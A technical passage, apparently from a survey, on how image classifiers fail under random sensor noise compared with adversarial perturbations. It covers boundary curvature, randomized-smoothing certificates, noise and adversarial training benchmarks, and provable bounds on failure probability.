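In the running example, the distance is 0.5. Even without ζ, the boundary's radius of curvature would have to be 7,680. The longest straight line through the space of valid images, from all black to all white, is only 55.4, so the boundary would have to be practically flat across that space. The requirement is easier to meet for an adversary limited to 31 random directions, since ζ falls to about 2.5, but the radius must still exceed 600.

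The theorem does not apply to ReLU networks because it assumes a smooth boundary. Where two flat pieces of the boundary meet at an angle, no ball fits into the corner, so R is zero. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) describes how such boundaries bend using the angles between neighbouring pieces, and finds sharper bends where few ReLUs are active.

The theorem's limit on curvature is sufficient for the law, but noise can be harmless on boundaries that bend much more. If the boundary curves towards the input like a sphere of radius R, then moving sideways by t brings it closer by about t²/(2R). The noise in the running example moves the input about 5.54 sideways, so with R = 61 the boundary comes closer by 0.25, half the original distance. The failure probability rises from 2.9 in ten million to Φ(−2.5), or 0.6 percent. With R = 31 the distance falls to about zero, and about half the readings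 are wrong. Noise therefore becomes a serious problem when the radius is around a hundred times the original distance.

This sphere bends in all 3,071 sideways directions. If the boundary bends in only one, even with a radius of 1, it comes closer by just 0.005 on average, because the noise moves the input only about 0.1 in any one direction. In general, the average shift is half the noise variance per input value times the sum of the curvatures in all sideways directions, so bends towards the input and bends away from it offset each other. The effect of random noise therefore depends on the average curvature, whereas an adversary can exploit the few directions in which the boundary bends most.

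Franceschi and colleagues use a condition that allows the boundary to have corners. Near the input, the boundary must lie between two parallel planes, one slightly closer to the input than the nearest boundary point and one slightly farther away. This must hold within a ball large enough to contain the noise, though exceptions with small probability are allowed.

This is enough for a statement about lengths, but it leaves small failure probabilities very uncertain. If the planes lie at distances 0.4 and 0.6, which is 20 percent either side of 0.5, the failure probability can be anywhere from Φ(−6), about one in a billion, to Φ(−4), about 32 in a million. A guarantee therefore requires knowing the boundary's position much more precisely than the square-root law does.

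### What experiments found

*Robustness of classifiers* tested the formula for partly chosen perturbations on networks that were standard at the time: LeNet, a small early image network, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet. For 1,000 images per network, the researchers searched for the shortest perturbation in a random subspace and divided its length by the predicted length. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces with a hundredth to a quarter of all dimensions.

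The agreement is impressive, but a hundredth of the dimensions of an ImageNet photograph still gives an adversary about 1,500 directions to choose from. The experiments therefore confirm the law for a restricted adversary but do not establish the probability of failure under random noise. The researchers could not compute the curvature in the theorem, and they judged flatness from two-dimensional slices through the decision boundary.

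Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, estimated the curvature of the decision boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, and it tended to bend away from the image. Training must have something to do with this flatness, since *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) shows that the boundary's curvature can grow exponentially with the number of layers in networks with random weights.

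In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) consider earlier curvature formulas inaccurate, including one of the form Fawzi and colleagues used. They derived a new formula, checked it on simple shapes and applied it to CIFAR-10 networks with smooth activations in place of ReLUs. The decision boundary curved more in the directions an adversary would use than in random ones. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, made the boundary flatter. Without adversarial training, the boundary again tended to bend away from the image, which should make random noise less harmful than it would be if the boundary were flat.

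But another of their results contradicts the picture of a single flat boundary. For each of 100 test images, they looked for the shortest perturbation that changes the answer, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. They stopped after finding 50 such directions for every image. In the ordinary network, each of the first ten reached the boundary within a length of 0.5. A linear classifier with two classes has only one such direction, since every direction perpendicular to w runs parallel to the boundary, and one with ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, has at most nine.

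Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a typical length of 0.71 within a 50-dimensional subspace. Nearly all of this movement is harmless for a linear two-class classifier, but that may not be true for the networks that Paiton and colleagues measured. The curvature at the nearest boundary point is not enough to tell, because noise moves the input much farther than the distance to that point.

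Sutton and colleagues trained networks to tell pairs of classes apart and tested them with both adversarial and random perturbations. They searched for an adversarial perturbation for each test image. In the median pair of classes, the search succeeded for about 90 percent of the CIFAR-10 images, 77 percent of the traffic signs and 53 percent of the clothing images. For each of these susceptible images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball with a radius 5 or 10 times the length of the image's adversarial perturbation. The table gives the percentage of susceptible images for which at least one of the 2,000 changed the network's answer, again in the median pair. It also gives the percentage expected if every decision boundary were flat and its distance from the image equaled the length of the adversarial perturbation.

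| Test images | Inputs | 5 times: measured | 5 times: flat | 10 times: measured | 10 times: flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2.57% | about 0 | 40.57% | 0.003% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 13.35% | 0.002% | 57.43% | 99% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 5.1% | about 0 | 36.07% | 0.02% |

The measurements support the claim that random noise is much weaker than an adversary. For most of the susceptible images, 2,000 random perturbations at five times the adversarial length failed to change the answer. But the flat model's predictions are wrong by factors of a thousand or more, mostly underestimating the risk of error. For CIFAR-10 at ten times the adversarial length, it predicts errors on 3 images in 100,000, while the measured rate was 4 in 10.

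Part of the discrepancy may come from the attack, which followed the network's gradient and may not have found the nearest boundary point. If the true distance was half the measured one, a flat boundary would produce errors for nearly all CIFAR-10 images under noise ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation. An overestimated distance cannot explain the Fashion MNIST result, where noise of that relative length did less harm than predicted, but a boundary that bends away from the image could. So one cannot put a measured adversarial distance into the flat-boundary formula and treat the result as a failure probability.

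### When noise favours some directions

Fawzi and colleagues also tested noise whose direction is related to the boundary. They found that the boundary curves strongly in many of the same directions near different images, and collected 200 of these directions from 100 training images. Noise confined to these 200 directions caused far more errors than noise of the same length perpendicular to them.

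Ordinary random noise has about a quarter of its length in this subspace, which matches the law's value of √(200/3,072) ≈ 0.255. Adversarial perturbations had 60 to 64 percent of their length there. A sensor whose errors fell mainly in these directions would be much more dangerous than its noise level suggests, even without an attacker.

The relation can also make the network more tolerant of noise. Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet images, a rough imitation of shot noise. VGG-19 mostly behaved as the law predicts, but for images with many white pixels it tolerated more noise than the predicted maximum. The researchers suggest that this is because white pixels often belong to the background, so the boundary's position is not independent of them.

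If the noise does not spread over many dimensions, its effect depends on the direction it happens to take. Suppose all the noise in the running example lies along one random direction, with the same overall size of 5.54. The standard deviation of the score is still typically 0.1, but for one direction in twenty it exceeds 0.196, which puts the failure probability above 0.5 percent. With independent noise in 3,072 inputs, the standard deviation of the score is 0.1 for every weight vector w of length 1, so this cannot happen.

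Even when all three premises hold, the input must lie far enough from the boundary for random noise to do little harm. Sutton and colleagues constructed a problem with a flat boundary where an input's typical distance from the boundary shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. The noise's component towards the boundary shrinks along with that distance, so the chance that a random perturbation changes the answer stays above a fixed level however many dimensions there are.

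## What a failure rate under noise says about adversarial perturbations

In the running example, the failure probability Φ(−5) followed from the distance to the decision boundary, 0.5, and the noise's standard deviation, 0.1. The calculation also works backwards. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ makes a linear classifier fail with probability μ (mu), its boundary lies at distance

r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

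from the nominal input. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, which turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For a failure probability of 1 percent it gives −2.33, so at σ = 0.1 the nearest error (the closest input that the classifier gets wrong) is 0.23 away. We don't need to know the weights to work this out.

Ford and colleagues use these numbers to argue that small adversarial perturbations should not be surprising. Even with a flat boundary, the noise's typical length of 5.54 is more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error.

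The distance to the boundary grows only slowly as failures become rarer. At a failure probability of one in a million, the distance is 0.475, about twice what it is at 1 percent. For a distance of 1, the classifier would have to fail less than once in 10²³ readings.

### How well the formula fits real networks

A deep network's boundary is not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on five networks. Three classified CIFAR-10 images, of which one had ordinary training, one was trained on noisy images and one was adversarially trained. The other two classified ImageNet photographs, and one of them was trained on noise. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network fails 1 percent of the time. They then looked for the nearest error within a distance of 1 from the image, using projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that follows the network's gradient step by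 step. Most results lay close to the line r = 2.33σ. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts.

They also examined single images. For one CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.05 caused errors in about 1.7 percent of copies, which predicts that the nearest error is 0.106 away. The search found one at 0.12. They then averaged many of the misclassified copies. Each copy was about 2.8 from the original, but their average was 0.33 away, and the network still misclassified it. Averaging cancels the random movement parallel to the boundary and keeps the movement towards it, which the errors share.

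The formula fits less well in other cases. With σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1 percent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and a search aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But a search that accepted any wrong class found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance. If the boundary at that distance were flat, the network would classify 38 percent of the noisy copies as indris. Either it often did so, or the indri region is shaped very differently from a half-space. In both cases, we can't infer the distance to one wrong class from the failure rate for another. For a CIFAR-10 image, the paper reports a predicted distance of 0.081 and a found distance of 0.159, but the failure rate it reports, 0.21 percent at σ = 0.04, gives a predicted distance of 0.115.

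These results look much better than those of Sutton and colleagues, who found that assuming a flat boundary gave failure rates that were wrong by factors of a thousand or more. The two findings are compatible because Sutton and colleagues calculated failure rates from distances, while these results calculate distances from failure rates. In the Sutton experiment on CIFAR-10 with noise ten times the adversarial length, the measured distance was 5.5 standard deviations, which gives a failure probability of about 1.5 in a hundred million. An image that fails once in 2,000 copies behaves as if its boundary were 3.3 standard deviations away. The failure rates differ by a factor of about 30,000, but the distances differ by a factor of only 1.7. The formula can therefore give a usable rough estimate of the adversarial distance from a failure rate, but it is almost useless for predicting a small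 failure rate from that distance.

### A theorem about noisy readings

One part of the argument needs no flat boundary. It rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a relative of the old result that a disc has the shortest perimeter of all plane regions with a given area. Take any set of errors that has probability μ under the noise, and enlarge it by adding every point within distance t of an error. A half-space grows least under this operation. Every other set with the same probability gains at least as much, so

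P( the noisy reading lies within t of an error ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ ).

The right-hand side reaches one half at t = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. At σ = 0.1 and a failure rate of 1 percent, at least half of all noisy readings therefore lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99 percent lie within 0.47. This holds for every classifier, whatever the shape of its decision boundary.

The distances in the theorem start from a noisy reading, not from the nominal input x₀. Suppose a classifier is right on every input within 5.71 of x₀ and wrong on all others. Noise with σ = 0.1 exceeds this length about 1 percent of the time, so the failure rate is the same as before. A typical noisy reading lies about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but x₀ is 5.71 from the nearest error. The ball of that radius holds 99 percent of the noise, so an error-free ball around x₀ cannot be larger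 if the failure rate is 1 percent. That failure rate alone therefore proves only that some error lies within about 5.71 of x₀. It sets no lower limit on the distance, because a tiny region of errors right next to x₀ would add almost nothing to the failure rate.

In a system with a real sensor, adversarial perturbations should often be measured from the noisy reading, because the network never receives the nominal input. If the network fails on 1 percent of noisy readings, an attacker who can alter the data between the sensor and the network can make it fail on at least half of all readings with changes of length at most 0.23.

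Ford and colleagues tested how close their five networks came to the theorem's limit by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and running the PGD search from each copy. The median distances from the noisy copies to the errors found were close to the maximum that the networks' failure rates allowed, so moving errors much farther away would have required fewer failures under noise.

Such failures are common even after training on noise. One CIFAR-10 network, trained and tested at σ = 0.1, had a failure rate of at least one in a thousand on about 40 percent of the test images. For each of these images, half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.31 of an error. At σ = 0.6, the failure rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the typical distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error to exceed 5.

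### Adversarial examples without test errors

Adversarial examples can also exist for a classifier that makes no errors on unaltered inputs. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) extends an earlier result of this kind by Bhagoji and colleagues, which depends only on how the classes are arranged.

Suppose two classes are equally common, and we can pair a tenth of the images in one with a tenth of the images in the other so that an adversary can turn either image in a pair into its partner. If a classifier labels both images correctly, the adversary can make it fail on both by swapping them. If it puts both in the same class, it is wrong about one of them even without an attack. Under attack, every classifier therefore fails on at least half of the paired images, or 5 percent of all images.

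This is a sound objection to theories that derive adversarial examples from errors on clean images. Dohmatob lists several such theories, and the running example shows the same weakness in them, because the linear classifier is correct on its nominal input but misclassifies a point 0.5 away.

The objection is weaker against an argument from errors in noise. Gaussian noise can reach every part of the input space, so any region of errors with nonzero volume has a failure probability above zero, even if that probability is too small for any test to detect. Dohmatob's pairs also fall outside the setting of Ford and colleagues, who assume that the disturbance never changes the correct answer. In a matched pair, the correct answer does change, because the adversary replaces an image of one class with a real image of the other.

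The theorem about noisy readings therefore still holds, as does the observation that five networks roughly followed the flat-boundary formula. The general claim that adversarial examples result from errors in noise is too strong if it means that removing the measurable errors would remove the adversarial examples. A network can process a million noisy copies of an input without a failure and still have an error 0.5 away, as in the running example, or much closer.

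### Turning a probability into a worst-case guarantee

A network's failure rate under noise can guarantee that a different classifier built from the network withstands every small perturbation, but it can't guarantee this for the network itself. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. Given an input x, g returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to x.

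Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and f outputs A on noisy copies of x with probability p above one half, so g outputs A at x. If an adversary shifts the input by δ, g still outputs A as long as f outputs A on noisy copies of x + δ with probability above one half. All we know about f is p, so we need the lowest probability that A could have after the shift.

The noisy copies of x + δ have the same bell-shaped density as those of x, shifted by δ. The ratio of the shifted density to the original at a point depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. The classifier f may answer B on a share 1 − p of the noisy copies of x. The share of B answers after the shift is largest if f gives them where the ratio is highest, which is everywhere beyond a plane perpendicular to δ, so the worst possible f is a linear classifier.

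For that classifier, the plane must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x so that the share on the near side is p. After the shift, the distance is shorter by the length of δ, and the probability of A becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This is above one half exactly when

‖δ‖ < σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23 again. The numbers match because both arguments have a half-space as their extreme case. Among all error sets with a given probability, a half-space is the best case in one argument because it keeps noisy readings farthest from an error, and the worst case in the other because its probability rises the most when the noise shifts straight towards it.

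If f is linear, the smoothed classifier g is identical to f, because by symmetry the most frequent answer on noisy copies is f's answer on the noiseless input. In the running example, p is Φ(5) and the formula gives a radius of 0.5, which is the true distance to the boundary.

With more than two classes, the radius also depends on the runner-up. If the most frequent class has at least probability p_A and every other class has at most p_B, it is

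R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

For p_A = 0.8, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, this gives a radius of 0.106. If we knew only that the other classes share the remaining 0.2, the radius would be 0.084. Earlier proofs by other groups gave smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues showed that their radius cannot be increased without knowing more about f, because for any longer δ there is a classifier with the same probabilities for which δ changes the answer of g.

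Because the proof assumes nothing about f, it applies to networks far too large for the bound propagation tools of 2019. On ImageNet, smoothing with σ = 0.25 gave a classifier that was right on 67 percent of unaltered images and provably right on 49 percent under any perturbation shorter than 0.5. More noise extends the certified radius but destroys detail in the image. With σ = 1.0, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44 percent, and 12 percent of images had a certificate for perturbations up to length 3. Later methods raised such figures, for example by adding adversarial training to smoothing, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022).

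### The certificate and the original network

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, and f may fail well inside the certified radius. Suppose f is wrong everywhere in a small ball of radius 0.05 whose nearest point is 0.01 from x. The chance that noise with σ = 0.1 lands in this ball is far below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰, so the ball has no practical effect on p or on g's votes. The certified radius of g remains 0.23, but an adversary can make f fail with a perturbation of length 0.01.

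A system benefits from the certificate only if it uses g, which means running the network on many noisy copies of each input and taking the most frequent answer. Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so both that answer and the radius are estimated from samples and hold only with a stated confidence.

The radius also does not cover the sensor noise itself, since a certificate of 0.23 around the nominal input does not apply to a reading 5.54 away. A certificate computed around the sensor's reading would protect against tampering with that reading, but it would not show that g is right there.

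The derivation does lead to one guarantee for the original network without any voting. Suppose an attacker changes the scene in front of the sensor, which shifts the nominal input by δ, and the sensor then adds Gaussian noise that the attacker cannot predict. If f was right with probability p before the shift, its failure probability afterwards is at most

Φ( ‖δ‖/σ − Φ⁻¹(p) ).

With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, a shift of length 0.1 can raise the failure probability from 1 percent to at most 9.2 percent, and a shift of 0.23 can raise it to 50 percent. In the running example, a shift of 0.2 raises it from 2.9 in ten million to at most 0.13 percent. Here the sensor's unpredictable noise provides the smoothing. This gives a probabilistic guarantee for every short shift, provided the attacker has to act before the noise arises. An attacker who sees the noisy reading first can shift it to an error 0.01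 away, if there is one.

Real sensor noise is seldom equal in all directions. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook* describes extensions of smoothing to noise that varies by direction, which certify regions of other shapes than a ball. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, one can rescale the inputs until the noise is the same in every direction and apply the two-class result. The condition becomes

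δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ < ( Φ⁻¹(p) )²,

which describes an ellipsoid. It is long in the directions where the noise is strong and short where the noise is weak. If the standard deviation along one direction is only 0.01, the certificate for p = 0.99 reaches just 0.023 that way, however noisy the other directions are.

### Training on noise and training on attacks

Smoothing works only if the network performs well on noisy inputs, and in the formulas above, a lower failure rate under noise corresponds to a larger adversarial distance. This raises the question of whether training for one kind of robustness also gives the other.

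In the experiments of Ford and colleagues, training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training each increased both the noise level at which 1 percent of noisy copies fail and the distance to the nearest error found. Training on Gaussian noise had the larger effect on the noise level, and adversarial training had the larger effect on the distance. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of corrupted images. On images with simulated shot noise, the ordinary network was right 59.3 percent of the time, the adversarially trained one 82.8 percent, and one trained on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.1 reached 91.8 percent.

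Neither adversarial training nor noise training makes a network robust in general. On images with altered contrast, the ordinary network was right 92.2 percent of the time, the adversarially trained network 77.0 percent, and the noise-trained network 58.9 percent. An ImageNet network trained on noise classified 57 percent of very noisy images correctly, but only 10 percent after JPEG compression that people can hardly see.

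Adversarial training can make a network less accurate under noise. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits classified 78.2 percent of images correctly under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9 percent for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to turn each pixel pure black or white first. If the threshold is 0.5, an adversary who may change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot turn a black pixel white, but the Gaussian noise has no such limit and pushes nearly 5 percent of black pixels over the threshold. The decision boundary of such a network is far from flat, so the link between robustness to noise and robustness to adversarial perturbations does not hold.

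Testing under noise is nevertheless an easy way to check claims of adversarial robustness, because it requires no attack. A defence that moves a roughly flat boundary away from the image should also reduce failures under noise. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for ImageNet networks that had merely deprived attacks of a useful gradient, such as compressing the image or reducing its grey levels. None improved performance under Gaussian noise.

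### Training for rare failures

The algorithm in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* trains a network directly for the probabilistic definition. It uses conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages only a chosen share of the worst outcomes. If we draw ten noisy copies of an image and set the share to 20 percent, training reduces the average loss (the penalty for a bad answer) of the two worst copies. A share of 100 percent gives ordinary training on noise, and a share close to zero approaches adversarial training.

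Probabilistically robust learning has a theoretical advantage in sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to come within a given margin of the best achievable performance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), the dissertation that includes this work, reports that probabilistically robust learning can match the sample complexity of ordinary learning, while that of adversarially robust learning can be arbitrarily high. Ignoring a small share of perturbations can therefore greatly reduce the number of examples needed. The result does not show how well a particular training program performs on a particular network.

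*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods on a common benchmark of 229 networks and seven datasets. The table shows its results for ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10. "Attacked" is the accuracy under a strong adversarial attack. "Stays right" is the average probability that an image the network classifies correctly stays correct under uniform noise of up to ±0.03 or ±0.12 per input. Multiplying this by the accuracy without noise gives the last two columns, the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both with and without noise. All values are percentages.

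| Training | No noise | Attacked | Stays right, ±0.03 | Stays right, ±0.12 | Right overall, ±0.03 | Right overall, ±0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.00 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.02 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 93.3 | 66.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.32 | not listed | 99.41 | 85.32 | 92.8 | 79.6 |
| Conditional value at risk | 89.91 | 0.00 | 98.67 | 68.27 | 88.7 | 61.4 |
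| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83 | 49.18 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 83.5 | 79.5 |
| Adversarial, aimed at rare failures | 86.35 | 47.39 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 86.1 | 82.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the "stays right" columns that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and they cautiously suggest that separate methods may have little practical use. The last two columns support a different choice for a sensor with known noise. At ±0.03, adversarial training with PGD raises the probability of staying right from 97.64 to 99.63 percent but loses 11 points of accuracy, so it gets fewer noisy images right than ordinary training. At ±0.08, the network trained on Gaussian noise still gets more noisy images right than the PGD-trained network, 89.8 percent compared with 82.1. PGD training catches up only at ±0.12, where the variant aimed at rare failures moves ahead.

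The noise-trained networks were also at a disadvantage at the higher levels, since ±0.12 is well beyond the noise used in their training. Uniform noise of ±0.12 has a standard deviation of 0.069. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a larger network on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.075, and it classified 90.4 percent of noisy CIFAR-10 test images correctly, more than any network in the table at ±0.12. The architectures differ, so the comparison is only indicative, but it favours training at the noise level one expects.

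Averages are not enough for a guarantee about a single input, so *PRBench* also counts the correctly classified images that withstand at least 99 percent of the noise. At ±0.03, 98.0 percent of correctly classified images did so after PGD training and 94.9 percent after training on uniform noise. As a share of all test images, the order reverses again, with 82.2 percent after PGD training and 89.4 percent after training on uniform noise. Neither measure shows how the networks compare at failure probabilities of one in a million.

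In the benchmark, conditional value at risk performed worse than the theory might suggest. The network trained with it resisted one attack on a third of the images and a stronger attack on none, so the first result reflected the weakness of the attack. Training took 61 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for PGD training, although *Probabilistically Robust Learning* reports that the method needs considerably less computation than adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues also found that the original code had counted images that the network misclassified without noise, and they corrected this.

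The zeros in the "attacked" column are consistent with the finding that training on noise increases adversarial distances. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 may change every input by up to 8/255, or 0.031, which allows a perturbation of length 1.74. A network whose nearest error moves from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore still fails every time. If a linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights withstands this attack, its input must lie at least 1.74 from the decision boundary. Noise with σ = 0.1 would then make it fail with probability Φ(−17.4), which is practically zero. This explains why robustness to noise tends to come with adversarial training. There are exceptions, since a classifier that uses a single input could withstand the same attack with a score of 0.032 and still fail in 37 percent of noisy readings.

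### Trading one kind of robustness for the other

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) reports a method that improves one of the two goals at the expense of the other, which would be impossible if the goals were the same. The method samples perturbed images from a distribution that favours errors close to the original image, and gives the most extreme samples slightly less weight in training. The table compares it with PGD training on two datasets and two networks, ResNet-18 and the larger WRN-50-2. Each cell gives the percentage for PGD training first, then the percentage for the new method.

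| Images and network | Accuracy under PGD attack | Stays right, noise scale 0.1 | Stays right, noise scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 45.80 → 32.53 | 95.26 → 95.53 | 77.03 → 80.62 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 46.54 → 31.94 | 95.59 → 95.98 | 79.98 → 82.19 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 22.48 → 17.50 | 89.27 → 90.77 | 46.90 → 59.78 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 24.04 → 17.26 | 92.06 → 92.28 | 58.99 → 67.12 |

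At the lower noise scale, the method gains at most 1.5 points and loses between a fifth and a third of the accuracy under attack. At the higher scale the gains are larger, especially on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. This could be a good trade for a system that faces no adversary. But the comparison includes only ordinary training and various forms of adversarial training. It omits training on noise, the alternative that takes the least compute, which did well in *PRBench* when accuracy was taken into account.

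The theory behind the method in fact leads back to training on noise. Its central theorem is a lower bound on the probability of staying right, written in terms of how far apart two probability distributions are. If one substitutes the definitions, the bound reduces to a simple statement:

failure probability ≤ (average loss under the noise) / (smallest loss at any error).

This is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be large when its average is small. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. When the network makes an error, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.01 under noise therefore limits the failure probability to 1.4 percent. Training on noise tightens this bound by reducing the average loss on noisy images. The practical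 algorithm departs from the theory by keeping its weights nearly equal, so it stays close to adversarial training.

The same inequality shows why good training results fall far short of guaranteeing that failures are rare. Using it to establish a failure probability of one in a million would require proving that the average loss is below 0.0000007, and a sample of noisy images gives only an estimate of that average.

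## Proving bounds on the failure probability with certainty

Several methods prove upper bounds on the failure probability instead of estimating it from samples. Researchers call such a bound sound, meaning that it holds with certainty if the noise model and the computation are correct.

Some of these methods carry the noise through the network and bound the distribution of its output. Others cut the input space into pieces and add up the pieces' probabilities. A network with two inputs is enough to show how both work:

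y = 2 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

The nominal input is (0, 0), the noise in each input is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the output is safe if y is at least 0.

We can calculate this network's failure probability exactly. Both inputs are negative in a quarter of all readings, and y is then 2, which is safe. If only one input is positive, the output is safe as long as that input is at most 2, which adds 0.477 to the safe probability. If both are positive, their sum must be at most 2. These points form a triangle, one quarter of a square standing on its corner. The square has probability (2Φ(√2) − 1)² = 0.710, so the triangle adds 0.178. The total safe probability is 0.905, and the failure probability is 9.5 percent.

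### Linear bounds and a tail inequality

*PROVEN* starts from the straight-line bounds on ReLUs that bound propagation uses. Let g(x) be the score of the correct class minus the score of some other class. For every input in a region B around the nominal input, bound propagation finds weights a and a constant d such that g(x) ≥ a · x + d. Whenever the right-hand side is positive, g(x) is positive too. If the noise never leaves B, it follows that

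P( g(x) > 0 ) ≥ P( a · x + d > 0 ).

The right-hand side describes a linear classifier, so for Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ the probability is Φ(m/√(aᵀΣa)), where m = a · x₀ + d. If the noise is independent, symmetric and never larger than e in any input, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on sums of bounded random numbers) gives

failure probability ≤ exp( −m² / (2e²‖a‖²) ).

With more than two classes, one adds up the failure probabilities for all the wrong classes.

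For the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, the lower bound is the score itself, so the Gaussian formula gives the exact failure probability, 2.9 in ten million. Uniform noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 ranges over ±0.173, and with equal weights it causes errors about as rarely as Gaussian noise does. But Hoeffding's inequality proves only a much weaker bound of 1.6 percent, because it uses the range of the noise and ignores its variance.

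In deep networks, the linear bounds lose more precision than the tail inequality does. For a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons, *PROVEN* certified every perturbation of up to ±0.00228 per input, and noise of up to ±0.00264 with a probability of 99.99 percent. Lowering the required probability to 5 percent raised the limit only to ±0.00265, because the linear bounds become useless soon after that point, however the noise is distributed within the region.

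The advantage over worst-case proofs also shrinks as networks get deeper. With the tightest ReLU bounds and a required probability of 99.99 percent, the advantage was 76.1 percent for two layers of 1,024 neurons on handwritten digits and 33.9 percent for four layers. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it was 10.6 percent.

Gaussian noise can leave B, where the linear bounds do not hold. A valid bound must therefore subtract the probability of leaving:

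P( g(x) > 0 ) ≥ P( a · x + d > 0 ) − P( x lies outside B ).

The size of B is therefore a compromise. In the two-input network, take the square in which both inputs lie between −3 and 3. On that range ReLU(x) is at most (x + 3)/2, so y is at least −1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2. This lower bound is nonnegative with probability 0.079, and the noisy input falls outside the square with probability 0.005, which proves only that the safe probability is at least 0.073. A square from −1.5 to 1.5 gives tighter linear bounds, but the noisy input falls outside it a quarter of the time. The proven lower bound on the safe probability rises to 0.51, about the highest this formula can give for a square centred on the nominal input.

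### A confidence ellipsoid

Fazlyab and colleagues choose an ellipsoid that contains the noisy input with probability p, and then try to prove that the network is safe on all of it, which makes the safe probability at least p. For Gaussian noise in n inputs, the ellipsoid is

(x − x₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x₀) ≤ c,

where c is the value that a sum of n squared standard Gaussians stays below with probability p. If one knows only the mean and the covariance matrix, Chebyshev's inequality allows c = n/(1 − p) for any distribution that has them.

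The proof replaces each ReLU with conditions that its input z and output v always satisfy: v ≥ z, v ≥ 0 and v² = vz. The last condition means that v equals 0 or z. A weighted sum of these conditions, together with the equation for the input ellipsoid, can imply that the output must lie inside another ellipsoid. If that ellipsoid lies within the safe region, the proof is complete. Finding the best weights is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. The matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, so it grows quickly with the size of the network.

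Replacing the ReLUs with weighted conditions loses some precision, but the choice of region shape can lose far more. In the two-input network, the nearest point on the safety boundary is (1, 1), at distance √2. A circle of that radius contains 63.2 percent of the noise distribution, so a proof that uses a circle cannot establish a safe probability above 0.632, even if it handles the ReLUs exactly. Chebyshev's inequality gives only the trivial bound p = 0 for the same circle, because 2/(1 − p) must equal the squared radius, which is 2.

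For the linear classifier, a ball that holds 99.9 percent of the Gaussian noise has a radius of 5.76, which already reaches far past the decision boundary. Chebyshev's inequality requires a radius of 175 to guarantee the same coverage. Fazlyab and colleagues tested the method only on networks with two inputs, random weights and a single hidden layer of up to 50 neurons, and compared the computed ellipsoids with 10,000 sampled outputs.

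### Functional multipliers

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, bound the average of any quantity that depends on the network's output. To get a failure probability, let c(x) be 1 if the network fails on x and 0 otherwise, so that the average of c is the failure probability. Then for any function λ (lambda),

average of c(x) ≤ largest value of ( c(x) − λ(x) ) + average of λ(x).

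This inequality holds because c = (c − λ) + λ, and the average of c − λ cannot exceed its largest value. It is useful if λ is simple enough for us to compute both terms on the right.

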